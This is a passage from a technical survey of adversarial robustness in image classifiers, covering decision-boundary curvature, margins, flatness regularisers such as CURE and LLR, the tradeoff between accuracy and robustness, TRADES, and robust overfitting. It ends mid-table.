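To compute the principal curvatures of a decision boundary, Paiton and colleagues subtracted the score of the neighbouring wrong class from the score of the correct class. The gradient of this difference is perpendicular to the boundary. The second derivatives show how fast the perpendicular turns along the boundary, and the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix are the principal curvatures. Networks with ReLU activations have no useful second derivatives, so they trained versions with a smooth activation, which hardly changed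 accuracy. They used ten boundary points for each of 50 test images.

Adversarial training flattened the boundary most near the data, at the boundary points the search had found, and less at boundary points between pairs of test images. The flattening was also stronger in the directions the search had found than in random ones, so it was concentrated where an attacker would search. This fits the perimeter theorem, under which adversarial training favours short boundaries. However, the boundary still curved one way in some directions and the opposite way in others at every point measured.

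Paiton and colleagues also used spheres, whose curvature is known, to test their own formula and earlier ones. For a ten-dimensional sphere of radius 1, every principal curvature should be 1. Their formula was correct to within rounding error. One from 2016 was off by 0.1 on average, and one from a 2019 doctoral thesis was off by about 150. They acknowledge that the older formulas may have been right for the cases their inventors studied. Still, older figures for boundary curvature need checking before being compared with the new ones.

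The search also recorded which wrong class lay across the boundary in each of the 50 directions. In ResNet-50, adversarial training made these neighbouring classes more varied for all ten classes except bird and ship. The entropy of their distribution, which is higher when the neighbouring classes are more evenly spread, rose from 1.41 to 1.98 for deer and fell from 1.74 to 1.39 for ship. Paiton and colleagues conclude that adversarial training weakens the link between closeness to the boundary and similarity of meaning.

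The result for class variety is less secure than those for distance and curvature. In WideResNet-70-16, variety rose for only six classes. For cats, it rose from 1.56 to 1.97 in the smaller network but fell from 1.53 to 1.41 in the larger one. Each figure comes from ten images and one training run. Paiton and colleagues considered one run enough because five runs on handwritten digits had given similar distances, but that check did not cover class variety on CIFAR-10.

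### How margins change during training

Finding out when a network's margins became small requires measuring them during training. Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, measured the average margin after every pass through the training data, using 1,000 images each time. They estimated margins with DeepFool, an attack that replaces the network with a linear approximation at the current input, takes the shortest step to the boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the predicted label changes.

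In ordinary training, the average margin rose sharply after the first pass through the data, then shrank, and it kept shrinking late in training when accuracy had almost stopped changing. Training and test images had similar margins throughout. The pattern was the same for handwritten digits (MNIST), small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and CIFAR-10.

Mickisch and colleagues considered two explanations for the shrinking margins and found evidence against both. Overfitting should make test error rise, but margins shrank even while test error was falling. A lack of capacity should also limit adversarial training, yet the same architectures kept much larger margins when PGD examples replaced half of each training batch. Under this adversarial training, the average margin fell only slightly on Fashion-MNIST and rose slightly on MNIST, where the final Euclidean margin was nearly twice as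 large as after ordinary training. The training attack had a max-norm budget, so some of the protection carried over to the Euclidean norm.

A more plausible cause is that cross-entropy pulls the boundary towards misclassified images, which lay much closer to it than correctly classified ones, until it passes over them. Each newly corrected image then has a small margin, which lowers the average. This cannot be the whole explanation, because images that had been classified correctly all along seemed to lose margin too. In adversarial training, the margins of misclassified images also shrank, while those of correctly classified images held steady or grew. The usual training objective nevertheless applies the same perturbation budget to every image, which is why some methods for preserving clean accuracy set a different one for each.

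Mickisch and colleagues tested adversarial training only on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which are much easier than CIFAR-10. Their margin estimates are upper bounds from a single attack, DeepFool. If DeepFool became more or less effective as training progressed, the estimates would change even if the true margin did not. They recommend checking the estimates with other attacks or with formal verification, which can give lower bounds.

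### Margins and features of the data

A margin depends on the direction you measure it in. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) restricted DeepFool to one band of spatial frequencies at a time. Low frequencies carry an image's broad shapes, and high frequencies carry its fine detail. For ordinary networks trained on MNIST and ImageNet, the boundary was close in the low frequencies and far away in the high ones. For those trained on CIFAR-10, it was about equally close in all bands.

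They then changed the data to test whether the pattern came from the images or the architecture. Swapping the low and high frequencies in every MNIST or ImageNet image and retraining largely swapped the margins. When they removed the high frequencies from CIFAR-10's training images, the boundary moved far from the data in those frequencies. The same happened when they took a network already trained on the full images and trained it for a few more passes on the filtered ones. These results are good evidence that a network's boundary lies close to the data only along features that help distinguish the classes.

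Small changes to those features can rearrange the whole boundary. In one artificial dataset, a network could separate two classes by a small difference in one coordinate or by a pattern of alternating bands in another. When each class lay less than 0.2 from zero in the first coordinate, the trained network relied almost entirely on the bands. When that distance exceeded 0.5, it switched abruptly to the first coordinate. Test accuracy was 100% in both cases, so it did not reveal the switch.

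Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found a similar sensitivity on CIFAR-10. They replaced 100 of a trained network's training images with adversarial versions, kept the correct labels, and trained the network a little further. The boundary moved far away from those 100 images in the directions of the original attacks, but changed much less around 1,000 unmodified training images. Test accuracy was 90% before and after. Margins can therefore grow around a few training images without growing everywhere, which is a reason to measure them on test images.

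Full adversarial training increased margins in every frequency band, and most in the high frequencies. The adversarial perturbations made during training on CIFAR-10 consisted almost entirely of low frequencies, so the largest gains were in directions that the attack hardly used. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues infer that adversarial training hides some informative features from the network, which then becomes insensitive to them. The filtering experiments make this plausible, though they removed features from the data directly, which adversarial training does not do.

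### Does flatness make a network robust?

Adversarial training both increases margins and reduces curvature, so comparing trained networks cannot show whether one change causes the other. To investigate this, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, reduced the curvature of networks without training them on adversarial examples.

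They first measured how adversarial training changes the curvature of the loss. For 100 test images, they computed the eigenvalues of the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the pixels, approximating the derivatives with finite differences. In an ordinary ResNet-18, a few of the eigenvalues were large. After 20 more epochs of training on adversarial examples, they had dropped sharply. A one-step attack also came closer to matching the strength of a 20-step PGD attack. At a budget of 4/255, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was 61.0% under the one-step attack and 56.9% under PGD, compared with 38.0% and 0.2% for the original network.

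A theorem explains why a flatter loss could help. Let c be the amount by which the loss must rise before the label changes, g the gradient of the loss at the image, and ν the largest eigenvalue. If the loss is quadratic near the image and ν is positive, the smallest alteration that changes the label has a Euclidean length of at least

(‖g‖/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1)

This bound shrinks as ν grows. It is exact when the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature, and these two directions were closely aligned in the adversarially trained network.

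The two-class linear model used earlier, with w = (2, −1) and x = (0.5, 0.2), has c = 0.322, ‖g‖ = 0.693 and ν = 1.07. The formula gives a distance of 0.363, close to the true margin of 0.358. With the same slope and no curvature, the distance would be c/‖g‖, or 0.465. Curvature of the loss brings the predicted boundary closer, even though this model's boundary is straight and its loss curves only because cross-entropy does. The theorem concerns the flatness of the loss, which is a different property from the flatness of the boundary. It also implies that a flat loss does not guarantee a large margin, because c/‖g‖ is small whenever the slope is steep. A flat boundary does not guarantee one either, since linear classifiers can have tiny margins.

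Curvature regularisation (CURE), the method that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built on this result, minimises

L(x) + γ‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖²

where the gradients are with respect to the pixels, z is a vector of length 1 along the sign of the gradient, h is the length of the step and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is large if the gradient changes over the step, which happens when the loss is curved in that direction. It takes two gradient computations, far fewer than a strong PGD search. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues applied it to ordinary trained networks for 20 passes through the data.

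Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained networks with CURE, which penalizes curvature. At a budget of 8/255, this raised robust accuracy under 20-step PGD from 0.0% to 36.3% for ResNet-18 and to 41.4% for a wider network, compared with 43.7% and 45.8% for adversarial training. They concluded that lower curvature causes the robustness of adversarially trained networks and is not just a by-product. Their experiment shows that penalizing curvature can produce much of that robustness. But the ResNet-18 trained with CURE was less robust than adversarial training could make it, even though its curvature closely matched that of an adversarially fine-tuned network. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that their quadratic approximation misses part of the effect, or that they chose the penalty's settings poorly.

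CURE's robustness mostly held up in later testing. RobustBench reports 38.50% robust accuracy for it under AutoAttack, about three points below the original figure for the wider network. The leaderboard lists the model as a ResNet-18, but its clean accuracy of 83.11% matches that of the wider network. The adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues, which has a different wide architecture, scores 44.04% on the same test.

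Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, imposed flatness across the whole allowed set. They measured how far the loss departs from a straight-line prediction:

γ(ε, x) = max over allowed δ of |L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ·∇L(x)|

Here γ is a property of the network, not the weight of a penalty as in CURE. It was around 10 for networks trained with one or two PGD steps, and around 0.1 for those trained with four or more. The change in loss under any allowed alteration is at most |δ·∇L(x)| + γ(ε, x). Local linearity regularisation (LLR) therefore adds two penalties to the ordinary loss, one on γ and one on the slope term |δ·∇L(x)|, evaluated at the alteration where the straight-line prediction is worst. Finding that alteration takes gradient steps, but fewer than adversarial training needs. Training with LLR was five times faster on ImageNet.

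Qin and colleagues compared four methods on CIFAR-10, using the WideResNet-40-8 architecture and the same smooth activation function for each. The strongest attack targets each wrong class in turn.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, weak attack | Robust accuracy, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.27% | 57.94% | 49.79% |
| TRADES | 88.11% | 53.03% | 50.53% |
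| CURE | 84.45% | 49.41% | 45.51% |
| LLR | 86.28% | 56.44% | 52.81% |

Adversarial training scored highest under the weak attack, but LLR scored three points higher than it under the strongest. Flatness affects the measurement as well as the network, because a weak attack finds more of the damaging inputs when the loss is nearly linear. AutoAttack later gave almost the same result for LLR, 52.84% on RobustBench. TRADES has a similar score on that leaderboard, 53.08%, but its entry uses a different architecture.

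LLR's success does not show the effect of flatness alone, because the method also penalises the slope. Qin and colleagues argue that under certain approximations the penalty on γ alone would suffice, and they report supporting experiments. But adding the slope penalty worked better on some datasets, especially ImageNet. CURE has no slope penalty and scored seven points lower than LLR in their comparison, but it also differs from LLR by checking curvature along only one direction.

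The activation function also accounts for part of the robustness. With the same architecture and ReLU activations, adversarial training reached 46.89% under the strongest attack, 2.9 points less than with the smooth activation. That gap is almost as large as LLR's lead over adversarial training, so comparing LLR with ReLU networks on a leaderboard would attribute some of the activation's effect to the penalty. Both teams tested their penalties as replacements for adversarial training, so their comparisons don't show whether adding a flatness penalty to adversarial training protects better than either alone.

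## Theory of the conflict between accuracy and robustness

Adversarially trained networks usually classify fewer unaltered images correctly than ordinary networks do, and researchers disagree about whether this loss is inevitable. Some argue that high accuracy depends on features that an attacker can reverse, so a robust classifier has to ignore them. Others argue that an accurate and robust classifier exists, but that current training methods don't find it with the data available.

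### One reliable feature and many weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives the best-known argument that the conflict is inherent. It presents a simple data model in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features is normally distributed with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

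Suppose that p is 0.95 and that there are 3,072 weak features, as many as a CIFAR-10 image has coordinates. Let η be 3/√3072, or about 0.054. The reliable feature alone gives the right label 95% of the time, while the sign of a single weak feature is right only 52% of the time. But averaging the weak features cancels most of their noise. The average has a standard deviation of 1/√3072, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, and its sign is right 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained only for clean accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features.

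An attacker who can change every feature by up to ε = 2η, or about 0.108, cannot reverse the reliable feature, which is always +1 or −1. But the attacker can move the mean of every weak feature from ηy to −ηy, and their average then gives the wrong label 99.9% of the time.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that, in this model, any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has

robust accuracy ≤ δp/(1 − p)

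against a max-norm attacker with a budget of at least 2η. With p = 0.95 the bound is 19δ. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy (δ = 0.01) can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, describe this as a result about linear classifiers, but the theorem covers every classifier.

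The bound comes from the inputs on which the two kinds of feature disagree. In unaltered data, the reliable feature is wrong and the weak features are right on about 5% of examples. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy is wrong on at most 1% of all examples, so it can follow the reliable feature on at most a fifth of these inputs. After the attack, the two kinds of feature disagree on 95% of examples, but now the reliable feature is right. The classifier cannot tell the altered inputs from the natural ones, so it still follows the reliable feature at most a fifth of the time and gets at most 0.2 × 95% = 19% of examples right. On the remaining 5%, both kinds of feature point to the wrong label. A classifier could get those right only by making mistakes on unaltered inputs where both kinds agree, which would lower its clean accuracy further.

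A classifier that uses only the reliable feature has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy, which matches the bound at δ = 0.05. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, for a slightly larger η, minimising the adversarial loss of a linear classifier gives this solution. Minimising the ordinary loss gives over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training therefore works as intended in this model but still lowers clean accuracy by more than four points. More data would not prevent this loss of accuracy, because the bound follows from the distribution.

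The model is artificial, but real images may contain similar features. According to *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026), Ilyas and colleagues attribute the conflict in trained networks to features that predict the label well but change under small perturbations. This would fit what Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues inferred from their margin measurements, that adversarial training makes a network insensitive to some informative features.

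### The TRADES decomposition and loss

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split robust error in the same way as the perimeter theorem splits adversarial error:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the error on unaltered examples, and boundary error is the error added by correctly classified examples with a margin below ε. The equation does not itself imply a conflict, since both terms could be zero. Zhang and colleagues used it to derive the TRADES loss, which weights the two parts separately.

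Both errors are counts, which have no useful gradient, so training needs a smooth substitute. With two classes, let f(x) be the score, whose sign gives the predicted class, and let the label y be +1 or −1. Let φ be a decreasing loss that is at least 1 when its argument is zero or negative, such as the logistic loss with base-2 logarithms.

1. The classifier makes a natural error when f(x)y ≤ 0. The natural error is therefore at most the average of φ(f(x)y).
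2. A correctly classified example adds to the boundary error only if some allowed input x′ has a score of the opposite sign, so that f(x)f(x′) ≤ 0. Dividing this product by a positive number λ doesn't change its sign. The boundary error is therefore at most the average of the largest φ(f(x)f(x′)/λ) over all allowed x′.
3. Adding the two bounds gives a quantity that is never smaller than the robust error and that gradient descent can reduce.

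Zhang and colleagues proved a more precise version, which bounds how far the robust error exceeds the lowest possible natural error. They also showed that no tighter bound of this kind holds for every data distribution. When they trained a network to tell handwritten 1s from 3s, the two sides of their inequality differed by less than 0.007.

For more than two classes, they replaced φ with the cross-entropy L, where f(x) is now the network's full set of class probabilities:

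L(f(x), y) + β · max over allowed x′ of L(f(x), f(x′))

The first term rewards correct predictions on unaltered inputs. The second penalises any difference between the predictions on an input x and its altered copy x′, which pushes the boundary away from the data. PGD searches for the x′ that makes this difference largest. The search must start from a slightly shifted copy of x, because the gradient of the difference is zero at x itself.

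The second term does not use the true label, so it can be computed for unlabelled images. But when the network misclassifies an image, the term favours keeping the same wrong prediction throughout the allowed set.

The weight β, which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ, controls how much clean accuracy the model loses in exchange for robustness. The bound holds for every positive λ, so the theory does not determine which β to use. The table shows how β affects a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and attacked with 20 steps of PGD.

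| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Raising β from 0.1 to 1 increases robust accuracy by 18 points and lowers clean accuracy by about four. Raising it from 1 to 5 increases robust accuracy by only six more points and lowers clean accuracy by another five. On handwritten digits, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by a quarter of a point, so the loss depends heavily on the task.

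These figures describe one method and do not show the best that any method could do. In the same paper, a wider network trained with β = 1 outperformed the model of Mądry and colleagues in both clean accuracy (88.64% vs. 87.30%) and robust accuracy under 20-step PGD (49.14% vs. 47.04%).

### When the true label changes within the budget

Zhang and colleagues illustrated the conflict with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, whose true label flips every ε. The classifier with the lowest natural error matches every flip, so it makes no mistakes on unaltered inputs. But every input is within ε of a flip, so this classifier's robust error is 100%. A classifier that always predicts +1 has a natural error of 50%, no better than guessing, but its boundary error is zero. Its robust error is therefore also 50%, the lowest possible.

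In this example, the first classifier also gives the true label at every altered input. It has 100% robust error only because the definition compares the prediction at the altered input with the label of the original. The definition requires the prediction to stay constant across a region where the true label changes. A network trained to meet this requirement becomes excessively invariant, meaning that it ignores changes that should affect its answer.

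The same criticism applies in part to the model of Tsipras and colleagues. With the settings above, an attacked example can have a reliable feature of +1 and weak features that average −η. In unaltered data, the reliable feature favours the label +1 by 19 to 1, but the weak features favour −1 by about 66 million to 1. A natural input with these features would almost certainly have the label −1, so the attack has turned the example into a typical member of the other class.

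*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) rules out such cases by considering only consistent perturbations, which leave the probability of each label unchanged. A classifier that predicts these probabilities correctly for every input is then both accurate and robust. The paper also describes a result by Min and colleagues, in which the conflict remains even with unlimited data if the attacker is strong enough to change the true label, but eventually disappears as data increases if the attacker is weaker.

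People still see the same object in a photograph after a change within a budget of 8/255. Raghunathan and colleagues conclude that an accurate and robust classifier must exist, because human vision is an example. Tsipras and colleagues had already replied to this argument by pointing out that people are less accurate than the best networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because the networks use fragile features that people don't notice. If so, human vision shows only that a robust classifier with human accuracy is possible. The last few points of a network's accuracy might still depend on features that an attacker can reverse.

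### How far apart the classes are

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) tried to answer the question by measuring the max-norm distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. If two images with different labels are more than 2ε apart, no input lies within ε of both, so no input has to receive two labels.

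| Dataset | Usual budget ε | Closest pair of training images | Closest test and training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

All the distances exceed 2ε. In CIFAR-10, even the closest pair of training images with different labels differs by 54 of the 255 levels in at least one colour value, while an attacker can change each value by at most 8. The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet exclude a few duplicates with conflicting labels and some very noisy images.

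Yang and colleagues then proved that if the classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and robust to changes of size r. This classifier gives each input the label of the nearest class, where a class means every possible image of that kind. An unaltered image is at distance zero from its own class and at least 2r from any other. After a change smaller than r, it is less than r from its own class and more than r from the others, so its label stays the same. From this proof and the measurements, they concluded that the conflict is not intrinsic to image classification.

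The measurements don't fully show that the theorem applies, because it concerns every image that could occur, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only the images in the datasets. They argue that images of different classes that lie very close together must at least be rare, since the test sets contained none apart from the excluded ones.

But a dataset can pass this test even when no accurate and robust classifier exists. Suppose we draw 50,000 examples from the model of Tsipras and colleagues, with the settings used earlier. Each example has 3,072 weak features, which are so noisy that any two examples differ widely in at least one of them. The closest pair with different labels would differ by almost 4 in some coordinate, about 35 times the attacker's budget of 0.108. The examples would look well separated, but a classifier with 99% clean accuracy could still have at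 most 19% robust accuracy.

Yang and colleagues object that the class distributions in this model are not separated, because normal distributions extend without limit and the reliable feature is sometimes wrong. They also note that the model's bound requires a budget of at least 2η, whereas the budgets for real images are much smaller than the distances between classes. The first objection is correct, but their measurements cannot show that the class distributions of photographs are separated. The second compares different kinds of distance, since 2η is the distance between the class means of a single weak feature and the distances in the table are between whole images. The attack adds up thousands of small shifts, and the distance between the closest examples does not show whether a classifier depends on features that such shifts can reverse.

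### Learning from too little data

Even if a very accurate and robust classifier exists, training has to find it from a limited number of examples. Tsipras and colleagues say that such a classifier may not exist for the distribution. Yang and colleagues and Raghunathan and colleagues think that one does exist and that training misses it. With more data, the loss of clean accuracy should remain if Tsipras and colleagues are right and disappear if the other two groups are.

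Yang and colleagues found that the networks did much worse on new images than on training images. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network resisted 10-step PGD on about 93% of training images but only 44% of test images. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 99.8% on the training set and 83.5% on the test set. The architecture can therefore be both accurate and robust on a set of 50,000 images. This does not prove that it could be both on all images, because a large network could also memorise a well-separated sample from the model of Tsipras and colleagues.

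Raghunathan and colleagues explain how training on altered examples can lower clean accuracy even when every added label is correct. In their linear model, the targets follow an exact rule, and training picks the smallest weights that fit the examples. Suppose the correct weights are (1, 0, 1) and the only training example is (0, 0, 1), with target 1. The smallest weights that fit it are (0, 0, 1), so the learned model gets only the first weight wrong.

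Suppose we add the example (1, 1, 0), whose correct target is also 1. The smallest weights that fit both examples are then (½, ½, 1). The first weight moves closer to its true value, but the second moves from its correct value of 0 to ½. Suppose also that in the full data the first coordinate has an average square of 1, the second has an average square of 10, and the two are uncorrelated. The average squared error then rises from 1 to ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 10 = 2.75. The error rises because the new example determines only the sum of the first two weights, and choosing the smallest weights splits that sum equally when all of it belongs to the first. This error disappears if the examples include enough independent directions to determine every weight.

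The evidence from real networks is mixed. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10 narrowed as they used more training images. By contrast, Tsipras and colleagues had found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training examples, especially on handwritten digits, and became a disadvantage only as the training set grew.

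Min and colleagues' result could reconcile the two findings, because it predicts that the gap against a weak attacker first widens and then closes as the training set grows. The two experiments may have covered different parts of that curve. Neither can show where the curve ends, since both stop at the size of the existing dataset.

Unlabelled images may help if the problem is a lack of data. Raghunathan and colleagues analysed robust self-training, in which an ordinary model labels many unlabelled inputs and a second model trains robustly on these and the original examples. They proved that for linear regression with unlimited unlabelled inputs, the second model's clean error is no higher than the ordinary model's, and its robust error equals its clean error. The unlabelled inputs show which directions vary most in the data, and therefore which mistakes would increase the error most. On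 CIFAR-10, the method achieved higher clean and robust accuracy than adversarial training alone, but lower clean accuracy than ordinary training.

More data may not be enough if the model is too simple. Morris and colleagues explain that Nakkiran analysed a problem in which linear classifiers cannot be both accurate and robust, and argued that robustness requires more complex classifiers. Computation can also be an obstacle. Yang and colleagues cite an example by Bubeck and colleagues in which finding a robust and accurate classifier takes far more computation than finding one that is only accurate.

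### Theoretical results from 2026

Morris and colleagues asked how far robustness moves the boundary when the classifier can label any set of inputs as class 1, as in the perimeter theorem of Bungert and colleagues. They compared the best classifier under attack with the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible clean error. They proved that, within any bounded region, the two differ by a distance of at most a constant times √ε, or a constant times ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth. The extra clean error should also be small, because both classes are almost equally likely near the Bayes boundary, so mislabelling a thin strip there adds little error.

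An earlier bound had the form ε^(1/(d+2)), where d is the number of input coordinates. For a CIFAR-10 image with ε = 8/255, that is 0.999, compared with 0.18 for √ε, ignoring constants. But the constants matter for photographs, because the constant in the smooth case grows in proportion to d. The theorem also assumes that the data have positive density everywhere and that the difference between the two classes' densities grows steadily with distance from the Bayes boundary. Real images may not satisfy these conditions.

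The finite-dataset version of the theorem requires on the order of ε^(−Cd) examples, with C between 1.5 and 3. For CIFAR-10 that is more than 10^6900, so the theorem cannot explain how a network trained on 50,000 images will behave. It guarantees a good result with that many examples but does not show that so many are needed.

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that some loss of clean accuracy can remain even with unlimited data. It studies a simplified transformer, the architecture behind most language models, which learns to separate two classes from labelled examples placed in its input. The inputs in each class follow a normal distribution, so the classes overlap. Even then, with unlimited data, adversarial training has lower clean accuracy than the best classifier for any positive budget, except in one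 special case of the data model. This is compatible with the result of Morris and colleagues, because the loss that robustness may require when classes overlap need not be large if the budget is small.

The conflict can also come from particular training examples. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) analyses a simple model in which the feature that identifies a hard example is weaker than the attacker's budget. Adding hard examples to the training set makes the classifier rely more on this feature, which raises its clean accuracy on hard test examples. But the attacker can reverse the feature on every one of these test examples, so robust accuracy on them falls.

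## Experiments that add regularisers, augmentation and weight averaging

Adversarially trained networks resist attacks on their training images far better than attacks on new ones, and many additions to the method are meant to close this gap. Some change the loss or the training images, and others average or perturb the weights. Most target either robust overfitting, which gradually erodes robustness late in training, or catastrophic overfitting, which mainly affects one-step training and can destroy robustness within a single pass through the data.

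### Robust overfitting and early stopping

During robust overfitting, robust test accuracy falls while clean accuracy keeps improving on both training and test images, so tracking clean accuracy will not detect it. Rice, Wong and Kolter described the problem in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2020). Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues reproduced it on CIFAR-10 in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021), using a common schedule that divides the learning rate by ten two-thirds of the way through training. Robust test accuracy jumped when the rate dropped, then soon began to decline.

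Rice and colleagues proposed early stopping, which means checking robust accuracy on held-out images during training and keeping the weights that scored highest. According to Rebuffi and colleagues, early stopping gave plain PGD training about the same improvement as TRADES. None of the other regularisers that Rice and colleagues tried, including data augmentation and a stronger penalty on the size of the weights, did better. Some reduced the late decline in robust accuracy but also lowered its peak. However, robust overfitting disappeared when Rebuffi and colleagues added 500,000 extra images labelled by another model.

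A regulariser can look much better than it is if the baseline doesn't use early stopping. *RegMix* (Liu and Ojha, 2025) compares its regulariser with an earlier method, FGSM-PGK, on a WideResNet-34-10. At the end of training, the RegMix network had 53.04% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and the FGSM-PGK network had 40.25%, a difference of almost 13 points. The best FGSM-PGK checkpoint had 52.36%, which is only 0.7 points below RegMix's final accuracy.

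*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* traces much of the decline to a minority of the training images. It ranks CIFAR-10's training images by how often networks misclassified them during training. When the learning rate dropped, robust accuracy started to rise on the hardest 10,000 images and to fall on test images. Accuracy on the easiest 10,000 stayed the same.

Networks seem to memorise the hard images instead of learning anything general from them. An adversarially trained network could reach 100% accuracy on the hardest 5,000 images when it was trained on them, but got 0% when it was not. It classified many of the easiest 5,000 correctly even without training on them. The ranking accounts for part of this contrast, because it selects images that networks tend to get wrong.

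Removing the hardest 10,000 images from training raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 53.36% and lowered clean accuracy from 87.19% to 84.70%. Removing the easiest 10,000 lowered robust accuracy to 49.71%. Pruning up to about the hardest 20% of images helped, but pruning more did harm, and the best cutoff depended on the perturbation budget. The paper therefore turns to label smoothing, which lowers the target for the correct class from 1 to a value such as 0.9 and spreads the remainder evenly over the classes. Smoothing only the hard images' labels raised robust accuracy about as much as pruning did, with a smaller drop in clean accuracy. The paper's proposed method smooths every label in proportion to the image's difficulty, so it needs no cutoff. The pruning results come from plain PGD training, so they don't show whether hard images still do harm when a network has another defence against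 overfitting, such as weight averaging.

### Catastrophic overfitting and gradient alignment

One-step training takes much less compute than training with PGD, but it can suddenly collapse, as Mądry and colleagues saw, leaving the model with high accuracy under the one-step attack and almost none under PGD. Adding a random start to the one-step attack helps but does not reliably prevent this. In Liu and Ojha's comparison, a ResNet-18 trained this way had 37.07% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at its best checkpoint and 0.00% at the end of training, while its clean accuracy rose from 73.81% to 83.82%.

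Teymourian and colleagues, who had found a pocket of misclassified inputs between an image and its attacked copy, also trained a network against a fixed step of 8/255, then attacked it with steps of other lengths in the same direction. Its accuracy was still high at 6/255 but dropped sharply under the weaker attack at 2/255, because the network had learned to resist a step of one particular length.

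A one-step attack finds the worst alteration exactly when the loss is linear, because the gradient then points the same way everywhere in the allowed set. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) proposed a penalty that keeps the gradient's direction constant. As You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, describe it, the method draws a random alteration η for each image and makes the gradients at x and x + η as similar as possible. This amounts to adding a multiple of

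1 − cos(∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η))

to the loss, where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The term is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are perpendicular. It resembles the flatness penalties CURE and LLR, but constrains only the gradient's direction and not its length.

Reducing this term requires differentiating a gradient, which is slow. In You and Lee's tests on a ResNet-18, one-step training with the penalty took 3.02 hours and reached 45.75% accuracy under AutoAttack, while ten-step PGD training took 2.34 hours and reached 48.33%. The penalty therefore removes the time saving that is the reason to use one-step training. N-FGSM, a one-step method that starts from stronger random noise and does not clip the result back to the allowed set, reached 45.17% in 0.58 hours. The timings are only a rough guide, since You and Lee report almost the same time, 0.57 hours,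 for ordinary training without any attack.

Teymourian and colleagues monitor gradient alignment instead of using it as a penalty. One-step training already computes a gradient at the starting point, to find the attack, and another at the attacked image, to update the weights. Comparing their directions adds almost no computation. In one run, the alignment began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 updates before accuracy under PGD visibly separated from accuracy under the one-step attack.

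Their method, SORA, uses the same two gradients to choose the step length. Suppose the slope of the loss along the attack direction falls to a fraction r of its initial value after one step. If the loss is quadratic, the slope reaches zero and the loss peaks after 1/(1 − r) steps of that length. With r = 0.5 the peak is two steps from the start, and with r = 0.9 it is ten. SORA applies this formula to a running average of r to set the longest allowed step, up to a cap. It then draws a random length below that limit for each pixel, so the network cannot learn to resist only a single fixed step.

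### Augmentation with weight averaging

Data augmentation replaces each training image with a randomly altered version. The standard choice on CIFAR-10, pad-and-crop, adds a border of 4 pixels and cuts out a random window of the original size. Cutout blanks out a patch of the image, CutMix fills the patch with part of another image, and MixUp blends two whole images. All of these help ordinary training, but three earlier studies, including one by Rice and colleagues, found that no augmentation beyond pad-and-crop helped adversarial training.

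Rebuffi and colleagues found that the other augmentations do help when training also uses weight averaging. This technique keeps a second copy θ′ of the weights and moves it slightly towards the current weights θ after every update:

θ′ ← τθ′ + (1 − τ)θ

Training continues with θ, but the finished network uses θ′. With τ = 0.999, θ′ averages over roughly the last 1,000 updates, or about ten passes through the data at a batch size of 512.

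In their main experiments, Rebuffi and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10 with the TRADES loss for 400 passes through CIFAR-10. They tested it with the two PGD attacks from AutoAttack and a third attack that targets individual wrong classes. For each setting, they trained two networks, stopped each early, and kept whichever did better on 1,024 held-out images. The table gives robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255. The CutMix figure without weight averaging is inferred from a gain they report for pairs of networks.

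| Augmentation | Without weight averaging | With weight averaging | Gain from averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
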